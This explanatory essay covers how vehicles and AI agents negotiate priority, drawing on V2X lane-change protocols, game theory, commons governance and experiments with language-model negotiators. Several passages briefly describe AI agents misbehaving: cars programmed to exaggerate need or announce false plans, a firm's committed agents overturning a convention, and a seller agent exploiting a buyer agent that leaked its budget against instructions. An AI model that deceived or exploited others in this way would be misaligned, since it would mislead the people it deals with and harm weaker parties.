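A negotiation takes only a few messages, but each one needs a deadline. The lane change described here follows the design in *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, a 2024 paper by Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues from a Spanish university and Toyota. They built the design to comply with the general framework of J3186.

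Suppose a blue car is stuck behind a lorry in the right-hand lane, and a red car is coming up in the lane to its left. Both cars broadcast intent messages with their planned paths for the next five seconds. Each sends a new message when its plan changes significantly, or after a second if it doesn't. The blue car also calculates a desired path, which it would follow if the red car weren't in the way.

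The blue car asks for help only if the lane change looks useful and feasible. In the team's simulations, the change has to benefit the blue car within five seconds and be safe if the red car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its new speed. This would slow the red car by about 7 kilometres per hour and leave it 9 metres further back after five seconds than if it had refused.

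If both conditions hold, the blue car sends a request every tenth of a second. The request identifies both cars and the manoeuvre. It also states when the blue car decided to ask and when it expects to finish, so both cars can work to the same deadlines. If the blue car receives no acceptance within one second of deciding to ask, it stops sending requests and goes back to broadcasting its plans, though it may try again.

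A red car that accepts sends a response every tenth of a second until it receives a confirmation. The blue car starts sending confirmations as soon as a response arrives, and continues throughout the manoeuvre. The red car slows down only after it receives a confirmation, because until then it can't tell whether its response has arrived, and it might be braking for a car that has given up on the manoeuvre.

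Once the blue car has changed lanes, it goes back to sending ordinary intent messages. When the red car receives the next one, it treats the manoeuvre as over. If the lane change is still unfinished three seconds after its expected end, both cars abandon it. The planned paths extend at most five seconds ahead, and the expected end must fall within them, so the whole procedure takes no more than eight seconds.

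One car can still drop the agreement while the other relies on it. If the red car accepts but receives no confirmation within the first second, it drops out and keeps its speed, while the blue car goes on waiting for a gap. Another round of messages wouldn't fix this, because the sender of the last message would still have no confirmation that it arrived. The ETSI report therefore has the blue car check with its own sensors that the gap exists before moving over.

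### The other car may refuse

This design has no message for "no". A red car that declines carries on broadcasting its plans, and it sends the next one within a tenth of a second so that the blue car finds out quickly. (The ETSI report adds an explicit refusal as an option.)

Traffic law gave the red car priority in its own lane before either car sent a message, so it can refuse the blue car's request without giving a reason. Under the rules in ETSI's report, the vehicle with lower priority must change its plan if the two plans conflict. The vehicle with higher priority may change its own plan if it finds the change acceptable. If the negotiation fails, ordinary traffic rules apply and the blue car stays behind the lorry.

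Negotiation therefore depends on a right-of-way rule. The rule determines which car has to ask and what happens if the cars fail to agree. Even if the blue car had a far better computer than the red one, it would still have to ask. Without such a rule, two AI agents would also have to bargain over the starting point, and the better bargainer would have an advantage there too.

The protection is weaker where the law gives neither car priority. In one of ETSI's examples, two cars with equal right to a gap in the middle lane are trying to move into it, and the one that broadcasts its intent first gets it. Because the order is settled in milliseconds, this rule favours the car with faster software.

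Cars can also tell each other how much a manoeuvre would help or hinder them. ETSI's report describes a scale of "cooperation costs" on which −1 is the best path a car could have if every other car helped it, and +1 is the greatest effort it would make to help another car. If an accident has closed the right-hand lane, a car about to reach the obstacle gains a great deal from a gap in the next lane, because it would otherwise have to stop. A car in that lane can agree to let it in and refuse a request from a third car that has no pressing need to change lanes.

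The scale takes need into account, but it is easy to abuse. Each carmaker uses its own formula, and the ETSI report acknowledges that two cars will assign different costs to the same path. A carmaker that wanted its customers to arrive sooner could program its cars to exaggerate their need, and other cars would find this hard to prove.

Sometimes one car detects a conflict and the other does not. For example, a car joining a motorway may accept coming within a second of a collision, while the car already there requires a larger margin. If such a conflict persists, both must normally slow down, regardless of which has priority, much as ships do in fog.

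### How often negotiation succeeds

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated their procedure on a 5-kilometre motorway with three lanes in each direction, where vehicles that left at one end re-entered at the other. Four-fifths of the vehicles were cars with an average preferred speed of 120 kilometres per hour, and the rest were lorries with an average of 80. The share of attempted lane-change coordinations that succeeded was 62 per cent with 10 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, but only 27 per cent with 25.

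At every traffic density, lost messages caused fewer than one in a thousand attempts to fail. In the densest traffic, 25 per cent of attempts failed because the other car was already busy with another manoeuvre. A further 48 per cent failed after both cars had agreed, mostly because the traffic changed and the car that had asked couldn't move over in time.

The percentages make dense traffic look somewhat worse than it was. A car that was refused could ask again immediately, and each further refusal counted as a new failure. Successful coordinations per vehicle rose overall with density, because attempts rose even faster.

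The simulation also leaves out selfishness, so its results describe cars that help whenever they can. None of the recorded failures came from a free car refusing to slow down. On real roads, a carmaker would have to decide how often its customers should lose 7 kilometres per hour to help other drivers.

When an agreement falls through, the red car has braked for nothing, and cars behind it may have had to brake too, although nobody asked them. The researchers propose a cancellation message, so that a car can release its helper as soon as the plan can no longer work. They also want busy cars to announce when they will be free, which would stop others from sending repeated requests.

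A 2025 follow-up by Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, examined whether better forecasts would prevent the failures. It compared cars that assumed the vehicles around them would keep their current speed with cars that knew those vehicles' planned paths. Knowing the plans raised the success rate from 57 to 85 per cent at 15 vehicles per kilometre per lane, and from 41 to 79 per cent at 25. The results were similar with a stationary vehicle in the right-hand lane.

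At the lower density, most of the improvement came from avoiding attempts that would have failed. Failed coordinations fell from 3.1 to 0.7 per vehicle per hour, while successful ones rose only from 4.1 to 4.4. Intent sharing helped the cars that asked for a gap, but it helped the other cars more by reducing how often they braked unnecessarily.

These figures are close to the best case. The software calculated other vehicles' paths up to 500 metres ahead with the same movement models that drove the simulated traffic, so the plans were truthful and nearly exact. A real car's plan can change when its passenger decides to take the next exit, and some cars might deliberately announce false plans. The setup also prevented any negotiation from starting within 500 metres of another, which removed nearly all the refusals by busy cars.

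A looser announcement may suit real drivers better. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, in *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, sent intent messages from human-driven cars on two highways in Michigan. One format listed the stretches of road the car would occupy at particular times. The other gave only a range of speeds and accelerations the car would stay within. A message with the ranges took 51 bytes, while a list with the same information took 431.

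The smaller messages got through more often, especially over longer distances. The researchers then simulated a car waiting to join a main road and found that intent messages gave it more time to merge safely ahead of an approaching car. Most of this benefit remained even when only 40 per cent of the messages arrived, because each one covered the next ten seconds. An AI agent could similarly promise to keep its requests to a server below a maximum rate, instead of announcing a full schedule.

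### False messages

Before a car brakes in response to a message, it needs some assurance that the sender is a real vehicle. V2X systems use digital certificates to provide that assurance. An authority issues certificates to approved devices, and each device signs its messages with a secret key that matches its certificate. A receiver can then check that the message came from an approved device and that nobody altered it on the way. The certificate also lists what its holder may send, so an ordinary car can't pass itself off as an ambulance.

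The certificates don't name the car's owner. To make tracking harder, each is valid only for a limited time, and cars switch between several of them. But a hacked car with several valid certificates might pose as several cars, much as the data company could split its job at the museum among many agents.

A valid signature doesn't make a message true. A car with a faulty satellite receiver will sign the wrong position, and a hacker may make a car do so on purpose. Misbehaviour detection is meant to catch such cases by having the receiving car compare each message with earlier ones, the laws of physics and its own sensor readings. For instance, something is wrong if a car's reported position jumps 200 metres in a tenth of a second, or if the car claims to occupy a stretch of road that the receiver's radar shows to be empty.

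The receiver can ignore the suspect message and report it to an authority, which looks for a pattern across many reports. The authority can then revoke the sender's certificates or refuse to issue new ones. That takes far longer than a lane change, so each car has to rely on its own checks in the meantime. The system is also hard to run across borders and manufacturers. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) from 5GAA, an industry association for connected cars, lists cybersecurity and credential management among the obstacles to a full rollout.

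False claims are easiest to detect when they are about the physical world. A false position leaves evidence, but a broken plan may not have been a lie, since a driver who promised to hold a steady speed will still brake for a dog. An exaggerated cooperation cost leaves hardly any evidence. Most of what AI agents would tell each other in a negotiation, such as how urgently they need something or the most they would pay, would be similarly hard to check.

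### Road users who cannot transmit

Most cars and pedestrians have no V2X radio, but traffic law gives them the same priority as if they did. A connected car has to detect them with its cameras and radar. It may also learn about them through V2X messages in which other cars or roadside units share what their sensors have detected. A car can therefore receive data about a pedestrian hidden from it behind a parked van. Standards also provide for status messages from pedestrians and cyclists who carry a device.

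Unconnected vehicles can disrupt a negotiation. If the red car opens a gap for the blue one, a driver who doesn't know about the arrangement may take it. ETSI's report treats this as a normal risk. When it happens, the cars change or drop their plan, and ordinary traffic rules apply.

An unconnected car is also at a disadvantage because it can't ask for a gap. If the blue car had no radio, it would have to wait for a gap to appear or rely on the red car's driver to notice its indicator. It would have the same legal rights, but over time connected cars could gain from favours it couldn't request. AI agents that can't use a market's negotiation protocol would have the same problem.

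### Right of way is given, not taken

A car also needs a way to stay safe around others without exchanging messages. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model turns the legal duty of care into conditions a car can check by measuring distances and speeds.

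It begins with the rule that a car should not hit another from behind. The minimum safe distance between a rear car and the car in front is

*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. The rear car takes *t* seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *c*. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance that the front car covers.

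Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared, and then it brakes at 4. The front car brakes at 8. The rear car needs about 135 metres to stop and the front car about 56, so the safe distance is 79 metres.

If the rear car took one second to respond, it would have to leave 103 metres. The formula requires a car with slow reactions or weak brakes to compensate by leaving a longer gap, whereas Rule 18 at sea requires other vessels to keep clear of a hampered one.

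The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops 11 metres sooner than the rear car allowed for. A designer could assume that the car in front might stop dead, but then every car would need a gap of 135 metres. Even with the original numbers, traffic at 25 vehicles per kilometre would have to slow to about 66 kilometres per hour, because cars 5 metres long would have only 35 metres between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

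Under those assumptions, the researchers prove that cars cannot collide if all of them follow the model. They analyze cars two at a time. Each nearby car may limit how hard a car can accelerate or require it to brake, and a car that obeys the strictest of these limits obeys them all. The researchers also consider making the front car speed up when another approaches fast from behind, but they reject the idea because the front car might have to brake for a third car at the same moment.

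A ship between two others can face this sort of contradiction when it must hold its course for one and turn for the other. The model avoids it by letting a car with priority drive normally rather than requiring it to keep its speed. Rules for AI agents in a crowded market would be easier to combine if they likewise only required an agent to slow down or wait. That works as long as waiting is safe, which it may not be for an agent halfway through a payment.

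The model's rule for junctions is that "right-of-way is given, not taken". A green light gives one route priority over another, but a driver with a green light must still stop, if there is enough distance, for a car stuck in the junction after its own light has turned red. The model also requires a car to avoid an accident that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another, much as a stand-on vessel must eventually act when the other ship fails to give way.

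The same principle applies to pedestrians. On a typical residential street, cars must yield to them. At a crossing where the pedestrian light is red, an approaching car may assume that people will stay on the pavement. If someone steps out anyway while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If the car is already too close to stop, it isn't responsible under the model.

This braking prevents crashes, but it also gives people a reason to push in. A driver who knows that every self-driving car will brake can get through the junction on a red light. Because the model assigns responsibility for accidents and none occurs here, stopping the habit would take a traffic camera and a fine.

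## Why would a stronger party keep a rule that favours a weaker one?

A driver can push in front of a self-driving car because the car is sure to brake. Stronger parties may similarly expect weaker ones to get out of the way. Whether a rule can restrain them depends largely on what they would lose in a clash.

Suppose two AI agents want the same slot on a server. An agent that goes ahead while the other yields gains 10, and an agent that yields gains 0. If both go ahead, the weaker agent loses 50, perhaps because its job crashes and has to start again. In case A, the stronger agent also loses 5 in the clash. In case B, the stronger agent gains 3 because enough of its requests still get through.

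| | Weaker agent yields | Weaker agent goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger agent yields** | Both get 0 | Stronger 0, weaker 10 |
| **Stronger agent goes** | Stronger 10, weaker 0 | Stronger −5 (case A) or 3 (case B), weaker −50 |

An even rule, such as taking turns, would give each agent the slot half the time and an average of 5 a round.

### When a clash hurts both sides

In case A, the stronger agent should yield if it expects the weaker one to go, since 0 is better than −5, and go if it expects the weaker one to yield. The weaker agent faces the same choice with more at stake. There are two stable outcomes, and in each of them one agent goes and the other yields.

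Conventions solve problems of this kind. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that they persist because everyone expects everyone else to keep following them. The telephone system in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. One person then had to call back while the other waited, and residents settled on a rule that the original caller would call back. A rule that the older person called back would have worked almost as well.

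Lewis thought a true convention hardly needs punishments. The police fine Americans who drive on the left, but nearly all drivers would keep right anyway because the oncoming cars do. He limited the idea to situations where people's interests mostly coincide. The slot fits that description less well than the telephone, because each agent would rather be the one that goes. A stronger agent's principal might therefore oppose an even rule while people were still choosing one. But once each agent expects the other to follow the rule, the stronger agent loses 5 by going out of turn.

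Agents that share no cue do much worse. The only other stable pattern in case A is for both to choose at random, with the stronger agent going one time in six and the weaker agent two times in three. At those odds, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. They clash in one round out of nine, leave the slot empty in more than a quarter of rounds, and each average a payoff of 0.

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, showed how players can improve on this by basing their choices on a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. If each player does best to follow the signal as long as the other does, the result is a correlated equilibrium. A fair coin that assigns the slot in case A produces one and raises each agent's average from 0 to 5.

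The players don't need to see the whole signal. In one of Aumann's games, a device draws A, B or C with equal chances. It tells one player only whether the result was A, and the other only whether it was C. According to Forges and Ray (2024), in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, both players get an average payoff of 5, compared with about 4.67 at best without the device. Forges and Ray also report that most people in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, although it is hard to tell why.

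Aumann (1987) showed in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that the outcomes players can reach are exactly the correlated equilibria if they start from the same beliefs about the world, each maximises its expected payoff, and all of them know this about each other. An even rule in case A therefore doesn't require the stronger agent to be generous.

### Contests between animals

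The cue that decides who goes first doesn't have to be related to strength. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) looked for behaviour that is stable, meaning that a rare animal behaving differently would do no better. When a fight does more harm than the prize is worth, a rule such as "the first to arrive keeps it" can be stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. The opposite rule, that the latecomer takes it, can be stable too.

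Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops where females come to mate. A stranger normally retreats when the occupant challenges it. A researcher named Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark on the other days. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long and damaging fight, probably because each behaved as the owner. A cue such as ownership prevents fights only if both sides read it the same way, which is why the rules at sea require an officer in doubt to assume the duty to give way.

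Maynard Smith and Parker also considered rules that make the stronger animal yield, which they called "paradoxical". Suppose the larger animal wins a fight with probability *x*, gains *V* if it wins and loses *D* if it is injured. It will keep such a rule only if fighting leaves it worse off than yielding:

*xV* − (1 − *x*)*D* < 0, or *D*/*V* > *x*/(1 − *x*)

A paradoxical rule, which favours the weaker side, can last only if the stronger side would lose on average from a fight. For example, if an injury does an animal five times as much harm as the prize does it good, the stronger animal must win fewer than five fights out of six for the rule to last.

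The biologists thought a paradoxical rule, under which the stronger animal retreats, was unlikely to occur in nature even where it would be stable. The "common-sense" rule, under which the weaker animal retreats, is also stable and can evolve from a wider range of starting points. Parker and Rubenstein (*Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, 1981) found that if animals occasionally fight when they should retreat, only the common-sense rule survives in contests where strength affects the outcome. The "big boat rule" among small-boat sailors is a common-sense rule.

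Designers of rules for AI agents have more freedom than evolution, since they can publish a paradoxical rule and have agents follow it from the first day. But mistakes could still make the rule not worth following for the weaker agent. In case A, it gains 10 if it uses its turn unopposed and loses 50 in a clash, so it would do better to give up its turns if the stronger agent went out of turn more than one time in six, even by accident.

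### When only the weaker side is hurt

In case B, the stronger agent does best by going, whatever it expects the weaker agent to do. If the weaker agent yields, the stronger one gets 10 by going rather than 0, and if the weaker agent also goes, it still gets 3 rather than 0. The weaker agent yields to avoid losing 50. The stronger agent then gets 10 every time, instead of the average of 5 it would get under an even rule, and the weaker agent gets nothing.

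A traffic light can't make the stronger agent yield, because it still does better by going through red than by stopping. Forges and Ray describe a similar game, in which a player can predict the outcome by repeatedly ruling out choices that are worse than another option whatever the other side does. Such a game has only one correlated equilibrium, so the players would ignore a mediator who recommended anything else.

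In that game, both players could raise their average from 3 to 4 by agreeing to let a device choose for them before it makes its draw. A player who alone stayed out would average at most 2.67. The stronger agent in case B would refuse a similar offer, because if the weaker agent had bound itself to obey a coin, the stronger one would average 5 by doing the same but 6.5 by going every time.

Repeated meetings can lead two parties to keep a rule if each can punish the other for breaking it. In case B, the weaker agent can do that only by going as well. Suppose it threatens to do so in every round until the stronger agent returns to taking turns. While both agents go, the stronger agent gets 3 a round, which is 2 less than its average under the even rule. The weaker agent loses 50 a round that it could save by giving in. The stronger agent can therefore expect to outlast it and then collect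 10 a round.

In practice, the weaker agent can't risk punishing the stronger one. If one clash were certain to make the stronger agent take turns again, the weaker one could recover its loss of 50 over the next ten rounds. But it can't be certain of that, and it may never meet the same opponent ten more times.

### How large must an outside penalty be?

An outside penalty could protect the weaker agent in case B. If someone fines the stronger agent when it is caught going on the weaker agent's turn, the expected penalty is the probability of being caught multiplied by the fine.

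The necessary fine depends on how the weaker agent responds. If it holds its right and goes too, the stronger agent gains 3 by breaking the rule, so the expected penalty must be at least 3. If the weaker agent backs down, the stronger one gains 10, so the expected penalty must be at least 10. With a detection probability of 0.2, the fine must be at least 15 in the first situation and 50 in the second. (At exactly those amounts the stronger agent is indifferent, so a real fine should be a little higher.)

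An expected penalty between 3 and 10 turns case B into case A. If it is 5, for example, pushing ahead leaves the stronger agent 2 worse off than yielding if the two clash, but 5 better off if the weaker agent backs down. The even rule can then survive as a convention, but only while the weaker agent is at least five-sixths sure that the stronger one will yield. If the expected penalty is above 10, the stronger agent does best to yield whatever the weaker one does. A penalty above 10 is the safer target, because a weaker agent that risks losing 50 will often back down.

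The fine also has to rise with the value of the slot. At the same rate of detection, a slot worth 1,000 would require a fine of 5,000. If detection fell from one breach in five to one in twenty, the fine for taking the original slot would rise from 50 to 200. Better detection allows much smaller fines, though who could detect breaches by AI agents is a separate problem.

### When the stronger side commits first

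The stronger agent also loses from a clash in Case A, which seems to make that case safer for the weaker agent. The stronger agent can remove this protection if it can commit in advance not to give way and prove that it has done so.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling asked who backs up when two trucks carrying dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. He argued that a party can gain the advantage by visibly giving up its freedom to retreat, and that strength and skill don't settle the matter. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

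Schelling gave the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. If the seller knows this and has made no commitment of his own, he can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

A principal can get the same effect by sending a representative whose instructions can't be changed, as long as the other side knows this. This is easy to imagine with software. If the stronger agent in case A provably goes every time, the weaker one must either yield or lose 50. The stronger agent again gets 10 a round, and protecting the even rule again requires an expected penalty of at least 10 for each turn the stronger agent takes from the weaker one.

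The advantage goes to whoever commits first, so the weaker agent could use the tactic too. If the weaker agent provably went on every turn, the stronger one would do best to yield and avoid losing 5. A simple agent that runs a fixed script and can't read threats might therefore do better than a cleverer one. In case B, the stronger agent would go anyway, and the weaker one would lose 50 each time it followed the same script.

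Speed helps in a race to commit. If both agents bind themselves before learning what the other has done, they clash, and the weaker agent loses ten times as much as the stronger one. The weaker agent therefore has more reason to hesitate, which gives the stronger one more time to commit first.

Bargaining over a price resembles case A in one respect, because both sides lose the surplus if they fail to agree. Suppose the seller would accept 60 pounds and the buyer would pay up to 100. If the seller's agent provably can't go below 98, the buyer has to choose between gaining 2 pounds and gaining nothing. The buyer can punish the seller by walking away, but many buyers would take the 2 pounds. If the buyer's agent is less skilled, it may not notice that the deal is bad, and then it won't consider walking away.

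### Users who police each other

A penalty doesn't have to come from a government. Elinor Ostrom (1999) reported in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that a very large number of field studies had found local groups creating their own rules, sometimes with outside help. She was answering the many analysts who have assumed that the users of a commons can't restrain themselves and need an outside authority. She also acknowledged that some commons had remained in trouble.

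In the long-lasting groups described in Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), the people who monitor compliance are usually users or answer to the users. Penalties tend to start small and increase with repeat offences. A small first fine would often fall short of the amount needed in case B, but in a village it also warns of a heavier penalty next time, because neighbours will remember the breach.

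In some irrigation systems in the book, monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Farmers take water in turn, and the next farmer waits nearby while the current one finishes. The farmer with the water would like a few extra minutes, and the one waiting would like to start early, so each watches the other. When detection is nearly certain, the fine for taking a slot worth 10 needs to be only slightly above 10, rather than 50. A queue of AI agents could work similarly if each agent could see when the one before it was supposed to stop.

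A stronger party may also share because it needs the weaker party's labour, as can happen in irrigation. Farmers near the source, known as head-enders, can take water before it reaches the tail-enders further down. If a canal needs more work than the head-enders can do alone, the tail-enders can offer their labour in exchange for a share of the water. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner, 1993) examines how the two groups decide whether to help maintain the system, and how bargaining can benefit everyone. It tests the analysis with evidence from Nepal.

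A similar exchange could give the stronger agent a reason to keep the even rule in case B. Suppose the weaker agent does something worth *c* to the stronger one each round, and would leave for good if the stronger one broke the rule. The stronger agent gets 5 + *c* a round by taking turns and 10 a round once the weaker one has left. Over many rounds, it does better by keeping the rule if *c* is more than 5. A concrete dam that needed no yearly repairs would reduce *c* and leave the tail-enders with less to bargain with. At the museum's server, *c* is zero because the data company gains nothing from the student's presence.

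The threat to leave also requires somewhere to go. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) lists differences in these "exit options", in wealth, and in the sacrifices that cooperation demands among the inequalities that can affect cooperation. Researchers have not settled how these differences affect a group's ability to govern itself. Ostrom's handbook chapter *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* names differences among users and the size of the group as the two major theoretical puzzles that remain. In a market of AI agents, the group could be very large.

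### Do AI agents form conventions?

Farmers who share a canal may have years to develop their rules, but AI agents can settle on a convention within a few rounds, at least when they have no reason to disagree about it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) randomly paired agents in groups of 24, all running on the same language model. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five games and weren't told they belonged to a group.

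With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, so the convention didn't depend on the same pairs meeting often.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference on their first move. The bias developed as agents reacted to their early successes and failures. In one test with two letters, an agent nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a failure, but its responses to mixed histories slightly favoured one letter. Over many games, this was enough to move the group towards that letter. A custom about who yields could likewise come to favour one side, and a developer who tested each agent separately might not predict this.

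Conventions could also be fragile. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added committed agents that always chose a different one. The share needed to convert the rest varied with the model and the letter. In one Llama 3 group, a single agent out of 48 (2 per cent) was enough, while one Llama 2 group needed 67 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one letter without any committed agents. Laboratory experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25 per cent.

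A company that runs thousands of agents could use some of them as a committed minority. If they all acted as though they always had priority, they might undermine a custom of taking turns. The experiment gives only indirect support for this worry, because the letters were equally good for everyone and agents lost nothing by switching. Under a right-of-way rule, agents that switched to yielding would lose their turns. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

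Agents from different companies may find it harder to coordinate than agents from the same company. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that players answer separately while trying to match each other. Models often did as well as people or better, but they did clearly worse on one set of questions where the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family matched each other more often than mixed ones. More reasoning didn't help, and one model's long deliberations often ended with an arbitrary choice, such as the first option on a randomly ordered list. With a published rule, agents wouldn't have to guess which option seems obvious to the others.

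Aharon and colleagues also used a game that is closer to a contest over who goes first. Two players see disks on a board and separately decide which of them should get each one. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b behaved much like a cooperative program that gives each disk to the nearest player, in effect a right-of-way rule based on position.

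The researchers compared this model with a smaller version, using choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. Both versions averaged about 28.5 points. The students averaged 32 against the larger model and only 19 against the smaller one, so the more capable model left more for the other side. Even with instructions to be greedy, the larger model left the students an average of 31.5.

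This is encouraging for case A, since both players lost the same amount if they disagreed and each had good reason to avoid it. The game lasted a single round and had no outside enforcement. Neither experiment matched a stronger AI agent against a weaker one or let an agent profit from a clash, so how such agents would behave in case B remains untested.

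## What do more capable AI agents gain from weaker ones in markets?

Researchers have done little testing of how AI agents compete over who goes first, but they have run thousands of price negotiations between stronger and weaker agents. If both sides would have traded anyway, every pound the better bargainer gains comes from the other side, so these experiments measure fairly directly how much a capability gap is worth. AI companies have since released stronger versions of nearly all the models tested.

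### A market among colleagues

The most realistic experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), used real goods. Sixty-nine of the company's San Francisco employees each spent under ten minutes telling its language model, Claude, what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. In December 2025, Claude agents bargained for them on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Each person had $100 to spend, and the agents closed deals without human approval.

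The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one market was real, an all-Opus one in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't learn which market was real until they had completed a survey about all four.

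In the mixed markets, people with Opus each closed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller of the same item and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its principal 12 or 13 per cent of the price. One buyer agreed to pay $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

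These estimates may be somewhat too high, since Opus agents may also have been better at picking promising trades. Much of the gain looks fair rather than exploitative, because all the agents could read the same listings and trade with anyone.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Respondents could see their results from all four markets, so they had more to compare than a shopper who sees only one result.

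Of the 28 survey respondents who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Chance could easily produce that split. But at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus to pass the usual statistical threshold, so the survey could have missed a real preference in a group this small.

The sample was also unusual because the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. They were trading with colleagues, and some wanted to treat them kindly. A business bargaining with strangers would have more reason to press an advantage.

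Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help much. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees at six offices traded books, re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions.

The book market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, not because they traded badly. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly identified which of two books its principal preferred in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

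### Selling and buying with a weaker agent

In Project Deal, having a weaker agent cost buyers and sellers about the same amount, but two larger studies found that it costs sellers much more than buyers.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, pairing each with every other and with itself. The agents haggled over 50 products, including vehicles, electronic devices and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The models range from GPT-3.5 to o3, and none is still among the leaders.

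To estimate the cost of a mismatch, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and, for each pairing, compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal. When R1 was selling, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than an R1 buyer did. When R1 was buying, weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less than an R1 seller did.

When a seller lowers its price, its profit falls by a larger percentage than the price does, because its costs stay the same. If an item costs 80 pounds wholesale, lowering the price from 100 to 90 pounds halves the profit. However, the average payment between two R1 agents was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate these figures, and they may be a poor guide to negotiating the price of a phone.

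Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied 9,840 wholesale contract negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes each unit for 30, and the buyer, a retailer, resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

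The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiate against the smaller GPT-5-mini, both as buyer and as seller, and compared the results with negotiations in which each model faced itself. The table shows the percentage of the surplus that went to the buyer.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3 | 41.9 |

The stronger model took more of the surplus as either buyer or seller, but the weaker one was at a much larger disadvantage as a seller. A buyer that switched from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-mini would lose 2.7 percentage points of the surplus against a GPT-5.2 seller, while a seller that made the same switch would lose 14.4 points against a GPT-5.2 buyer.

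Part of GPT-5.2's advantage as a seller came from holding out longer. In the mixed pairings, it took 2.46 rounds on average to reach a deal and earned $931, while GPT-5-mini took 2.03 rounds and earned $680.

It isn't clear why a weak seller loses more than a weak buyer. Private information can't explain both results, because the seller had it in the consumer study and the buyer had it in the wholesale one. Small shops that sell through a cheap agent may lose more than shoppers who buy through one.

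### Losses from plain mistakes

A weak agent can also lose money without a stronger opponent. Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer's agent a budget and told it to refuse any deal above that amount. The smallest model in the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in about 6 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in fewer than 2 per cent. All the breaches came when the budget was below the retail price, so they would affect people with little to spend. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900.

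Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked early on for the buyer's budget and the agent disclosed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure. This is exploitation, because the seller gains from the other agent's error.

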